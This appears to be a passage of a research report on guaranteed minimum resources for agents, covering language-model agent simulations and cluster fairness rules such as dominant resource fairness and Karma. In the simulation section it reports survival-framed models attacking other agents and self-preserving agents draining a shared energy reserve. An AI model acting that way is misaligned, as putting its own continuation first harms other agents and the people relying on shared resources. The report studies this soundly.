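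The donations did little for the group as a whole. The five agents were active for a combined 109 of 150 possible rounds under the selfish goal and 112 under the group goal. The larger models lasted longer, but two of the small ones now sometimes ran out too. Maasai herders are supposed to avoid running out by giving only what they can spare. The recipients were also the least efficient members, earning less than half a unit for each unit they spent.

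With half as many jobs, the larger models mostly did worse, but there was no general decline of the kind Hansen and colleagues expected. All three small models still stayed active throughout under the selfish goal. Two of them earned more under the group goal than they had with twice as many jobs, perhaps because a shorter list made good jobs easier to find.

*TerraLingua* (2026) simulated language-model agents that could leave lasting objects for others to use. Aggression and territorial behaviour were rare, but both were more common when food was abundant than when it was scarcer. Moderate scarcity encouraged coordination because agents had more to gain from working together.

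Abundance may also fail to reach the agents that need it. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) had 100 language-model agents run a simulated town based on a tourist district in Nepal. When tourist demand rose twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its previous level, but wages rose by only 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. A payment to each agent would not have depended on employers passing on their gains.

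The nearest thing to a basic income in these societies appears in *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), which simulates how opinions spread among 20 language-model households. The simulated government's basic income is fixed at 5 units, so the results can't show how the households would have behaved without it.

### Does "survival" mean anything to a model?

In the games of Backmann and colleagues, a bankrupt company loses its remaining rounds, but the model playing it can start a new run immediately. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" only as an analogy for having energy left to operate. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models pick up survival-oriented habits from their training text. The threat of being switched off can change what a model does whether or not the model minds it, so a designer doesn't have to settle that question.

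The effect depends heavily on how the prompt presents the situation. When Masumori and Ikegami called their simulation a "game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Judging by these percentages, each model probably had only six trials per wording. With so few trials, a change as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

The larger experiment by Backmann and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Presenting the games as moral stories instead of describing them neutrally raised average cooperation from 17% to 41%, more than twice the effect of the bankruptcy rule. Their public goods stories are further evidence that the description matters. The pot was split without being multiplied, so contributions only moved money between players. Models still contributed more than half of their money on average, apparently because the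 story made contributing seem right.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning matters less. When Backmann and colleagues reworded two of their prompts, moral choices shifted by an average of 1.8 percentage points. However, they tested this on only two models, and no player in those runs came close to bankruptcy.

The same model can behave differently in two versions of one game. Fable 5 almost always investigated when paired with Malenfant's scripted partner, but it investigated only 27% of the time when it played both parts at the standard fee of 0.10. Differences between models are also large. Regmi and colleagues found that replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured in their town, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. A designer would therefore have to test a guarantee with the models and prompts the agents use.

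A language-model agent also has to know about a guarantee to respond to it. In Sugarscape, a payment keeps an agent alive without the agent having to understand it, but a language model that receives a payment and is still told it faces ruin may keep acting as if it were desperate. A language model that is told of a guarantee nobody intends to honour may cooperate and then go bankrupt.

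## How do shared computer systems guarantee each user a fair minimum?

A language-model agent may ignore a guarantee that its prompt doesn't mention, but the software that runs a computer cluster can enforce one without notifying the programs. A cluster is a group of connected machines that many users share, often teams within one company. Each user wants to finish its own work and has no reason to care about anyone else's. Sharing can benefit all of them because each can use capacity that others leave idle. But a user will join only if it does at least as well as it would with its own equal share of the machines.

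### Dividing one resource, then several

When users share a single resource, the usual rule is max-min fairness, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving any user more than it asks for. If three users share a processor and one wants only 20% of its time, the other two get 40% each. Every user can have at least a third of the time, and a user gains no useful time by asking for more than it needs.

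Programs need both processors and memory, in different proportions. One simple rule adds up each user's shares of all the resources and makes the totals equal. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a different rule because equal totals can break the guarantee. An example from their conference talk divides 70 processors and 70 GB of memory between two users. Each of the first user's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 GB, and each of the second's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. Equal totals give the first user 30 processors and 30 GB, enough for 15 tasks. The first user could run 17.5 tasks with half the cluster to itself, so it would do better not to share.

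### How dominant resource fairness works

The rule first finds each user's dominant resource, which is the one its tasks need most of as a fraction of the cluster's supply. It then makes all users' shares of their dominant resources equal and as large as possible. In practice, whenever there is room for another task, the scheduler starts one for the user with the smallest share of its dominant resource.

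Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. User A's tasks need 1 processor and 4 GB each, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. User B's tasks need 3 processors and 1 GB each, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. If A goes first, the scheduler starts tasks in this order:

| Task | Goes to | A's share of memory | B's share of processors |
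|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2/9 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| 3 | A | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| 4 | B | 4/9 | 6/9 |
| 5 | A | 6/9 | 6/9 |

A runs 3 tasks and B runs 2, which gives each two thirds of its dominant resource and uses all 9 processors. An even split would give each user 4.5 processors and 9 GB of memory. A would then have enough memory for only 2.25 tasks, and B would have enough processors for only 1.5.

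Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula that shows why the rule never does worse than an equal split. Let $d_{ir}$ be the fraction of resource *r* that user *i* takes up for each unit of its dominant share. This is 1 for the dominant resource and at most 1 for any other. With *n* users, the common dominant share *x* is

$$x = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_i d_{ir}} \ge \frac{1}{n}$$

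For processors in the example, the sum is 1/2 for A plus 1 for B, so *x* is 2/3. Each user adds at most 1, so the sum never exceeds *n* and *x* is always at least 1/*n*. An equal split gives a user exactly 1/*n* of its dominant resource, so it can't support more tasks than a share of *x* does.

### What the rule guarantees

Ghodsi and colleagues proved four properties, which the example illustrates:

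- **Sharing incentive.** No user does worse than with an equal split.
- **Strategy-proofness.** No user can run more tasks by lying about its needs. If A claims that its tasks need 8 GB each, it gets 14.4 GB instead of 12, but only 1.8 processors, enough for 1.8 tasks.
- **Envy-freeness.** No user prefers another's allocation. A could run only half a task with B's 2 GB, and B could run only one with A's 3 processors.
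- **Pareto efficiency.** No user can gain unless another loses. The example leaves 4 GB idle, but neither user can use it without another processor.

The sharing incentive also protects honest users from other users' false claims. If A claims to need 2 processors per task instead of 1, the dominant shares fall to one half. A can then run only 2.25 tasks, and B drops from 2 tasks to 1.5, which is what an equal split would have given it. *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016) describes this guarantee as a minimum that holds whatever the other users demand.

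Such protection matters because people try to cheat. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they kept the machines busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran programs that did nothing useful to reach the target.

A market is easier to manipulate than dominant resource fairness. Suppose each user starts with half of everything and trades at competitive prices. A would run about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, more in total than the 3 and 2 they would run under dominant resource fairness. But if B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, its share of the processors rises from 55% to 60%, and it can run 1.8 tasks.

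Metin (2025) reports in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* that under the original rule, too, a user can get more resources by inflating its demands. This doesn't necessarily contradict the proof, which concerns useful work. A also got more memory by making a false claim about memory, but it ran fewer tasks.

The proofs assume that each user needs resources in fixed proportions and can use a fraction of a task. Real tasks often can't start until they have everything they need. If two users each need a whole processor and there is only one, either it stands idle or one user envies the other. Parkes and colleagues proved that with indivisible tasks, no rule can combine the sharing incentive, Pareto efficiency and strategy-proofness. Their alternative keeps the first two and limits envy to the equivalent of one task, but users may gain by lying.

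The guarantee can also reduce the total amount of work the system does. If work is measured as the sum of the dominant shares that users can put to use, dominant resource fairness may achieve only about 1/*m* of the best possible total when there are *m* resources. Parkes and colleagues showed that every rule with even one of three properties (a sharing incentive, envy-freeness or strategy-proofness) has this weakness.

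### When needs change over time

The proofs also assume that users' needs stay the same, but in practice needs often vary widely. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) examined records from Google and the database company Snowflake and found that for 40% to 70% of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average.

A scheduler that applies max-min fairness separately in each period ignores who gave up resources earlier. In one example, three users share 6 units per period, and each wants 10 units in total over five periods. User X gets all 10, but user Z gets only 5 because Z needs little at first and a lot later, when everyone else is also busy.

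Karma, the scheme that Vuppalapati and colleagues propose, uses credits to keep track. In the example, each user's fair share is 2 units, of which 1 is guaranteed in every period. The remaining 3 units go into a pool, along with any guaranteed units that users don't need. Taking a unit from the pool costs one credit. A user earns a credit when someone borrows a unit it gave up, and everyone gets one free credit per period. If the pool runs short, users with the most credits have priority. Everyone starts with 6 credits, and the table shows the units each user receives, with its credits at the end of the period in brackets:

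| Period | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (5) | 2 (6) | 1 (7) |
| 2 | 3 (4) | 0 (8) | 0 (9) |
| 3 | 0 (6) | 3 (7) | 0 (11) |
| 4 | 1 (7) | 1 (8) | 4 (9) |
| 5 | 1 (8) | 2 (8) | 3 (8) |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** | **8** |

Vuppalapati and colleagues also tested Karma with the memory demands of 100 Snowflake customers. Under max-min fairness, the best-off user received four times as much as the worst-off, but under Karma only 1.5 times as much. Both schemes used about 95% of the memory. In further tests, some users hoarded resources by always claiming at least their fair share. If they had reported their needs honestly, the share of those needs that Karma met would have risen by between 17% and 60%.

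Under Karma, users can't gain by overstating their needs, but they may gain by understating them. A user that knows everyone's future demands could increase its total this way by up to half. If it guesses wrong, it could lose up to two thirds of its total when there are four users. But the proofs cover only the version of Karma without a guaranteed minimum in each period. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) finds a similar problem when users share several resources. A version of dominant resource fairness that takes past allocations into account is still efficient and envy-free, but users can gain by lying.

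Karma can also violate the original guarantee that nobody loses by sharing. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) simulated 50 users with demands from Google's records. Under Karma, about 36% of users did worse than if they had kept their own resources, though even the worst-off typically lost only about 4%. They propose a rule called LendRecoup, which entitles each user to its own contribution plus what it has lent, or minus what it owes. No user lost out under this rule.

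Suppose three users each contribute 1 unit per round for three rounds. Two of them want 2 units in every round, while the third wants nothing in the first two rounds and 6 in the last. Max-min fairness gives the first two users 4 units each in total and the third only 1. LendRecoup gives the third user all 3 units in the last round, so everyone ends with 3, but the other two get nothing in that round. If their programs needed half a unit in every round to keep running, both would shut down. Karma, set to guarantee each user half of their contribution, would give them 0.5 each in the last round and the third user 2. Agents that can't survive a gap therefore need a guaranteed minimum in each period, even if their totals over time are fair.

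Credits also resemble the Maasai's system of debts more than their need-based gifts, because a user that borrows heavily has a weaker claim later. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule treating users alike can repay lenders in this way, waste nothing and make lying pointless.

### Sharing hardware among AI agents

AI agents built on language models compete mainly for memory. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the memory that coding agents' programs used on 144 tasks. The agents' basic software needed about 185 MB, but running a test or installing a package could raise the total to several gigabytes for a second or two. In the most extreme case, the peak was 15.4 times the average.

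A fixed memory limit works poorly for such agents. If the operator reserves enough for the peak, over 90% of the memory is wasted, and a machine with 128 GB can host only 32 to 64 agents. If the operator sets the limit at the average, the operating system kills an agent when its memory use spikes, and the agent loses its accumulated work. Past runs don't reliably predict what an agent will need, since three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Zheng and colleagues propose letting agents declare what they need before each step, while the operating system enforces the limits.

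An agent's owner may not want equal shares. *eFAIR* (2026) notes that equal resources can produce different rates of progress. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its guarantee on when an agent finishes. Suppose two agents each need a whole graphics processor (GPU) for 10 minutes. If they share it equally, both finish after 20 minutes, but if they take turns, one finishes after 10 minutes and the other still finishes after 20. *Justitia* works out the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing, then serves them in that order.

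In tests with 300 agents, Justitia cut the average completion time by 57.5% compared with VTC, a scheduler that favours whoever has received the least service so far. About 92% of agents finished no later than under VTC, and the longest delay among the rest was 26%. Yang and colleagues also proved that Justitia never finishes an agent's work more than a fixed amount of time later than ideal equal sharing would. A rule that always served the shortest job first was about as fast on average, but under it a steady stream of small jobs could delay a large one forever.

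*SAGA* (2026) gives priority to urgent tasks. It measures urgency by dividing the processing time a task still needs by the time left before its deadline. A task that needs 60 seconds of processing scores 2 if it is due in 30 seconds and 0.5 if it is due in 120. Unless the system checks deadlines, a task's owner could move it up the queue by claiming an earlier one.

### Why users don't need shared values

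None of these rules depends on users' ethics, so an egoist and an altruist with the same tasks get the same allocation. The rules work because the scheduler controls the machines. A program can't attack another program and take its memory the way greedy agents in Sugarscape can attack a victim and take its food.

Without such control, selfish agents can ruin a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let groups of four language-model agents, instructed to keep themselves running, draw on a shared energy reserve. Groups of GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve when it could renew itself fast enough to meet demand, but took too much when it couldn't. A scheduler could have capped what each agent took, but it couldn't have increased the supply.

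To guarantee each user a minimum, a shared system must be able to take resources back. Kueue, which manages jobs on clusters, lets teams borrow each other's unused capacity, but it can stop a borrower's job to make room for a team that has less than its share. It decides whose jobs to interrupt by comparing dominant resource shares, according to its *Fair Sharing* page. If Kueue couldn't stop jobs, a team that lent capacity would have to wait for the borrower to return it.

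AI can help with requests without controlling the allocation. In *Diamond Agent* (2026), an AI system suggested between 4 and 64 processors for one job, and fixed rules then determined the amount. The job took 42 seconds with 64 processors and 226 seconds with 4. Because fixed rules determine the final allocation, a mistaken or self-serving suggestion can't override another user's guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on each user registering only once. If A in the earlier example registered as two users, dominant resource fairness would give each account 46% of the memory. A would then run about 4.2 tasks instead of 3, while B would run 1.4, fewer than it could run on half the cluster. A flat payment has the same weakness if an agent can collect it under several names.

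When users contribute different amounts, the sharing incentive guarantees each one at least the resources its own contribution would provide. This does not protect users from poverty, since a user that contributes nothing may get nothing. To cover that user, the operator would have to give it resources that someone else contributed.

Control is also harder on a road than in a cluster. A scheduler can prevent a task from starting, but the proposed tokens for self-driving cars couldn't physically stop a car from entering a junction out of turn.
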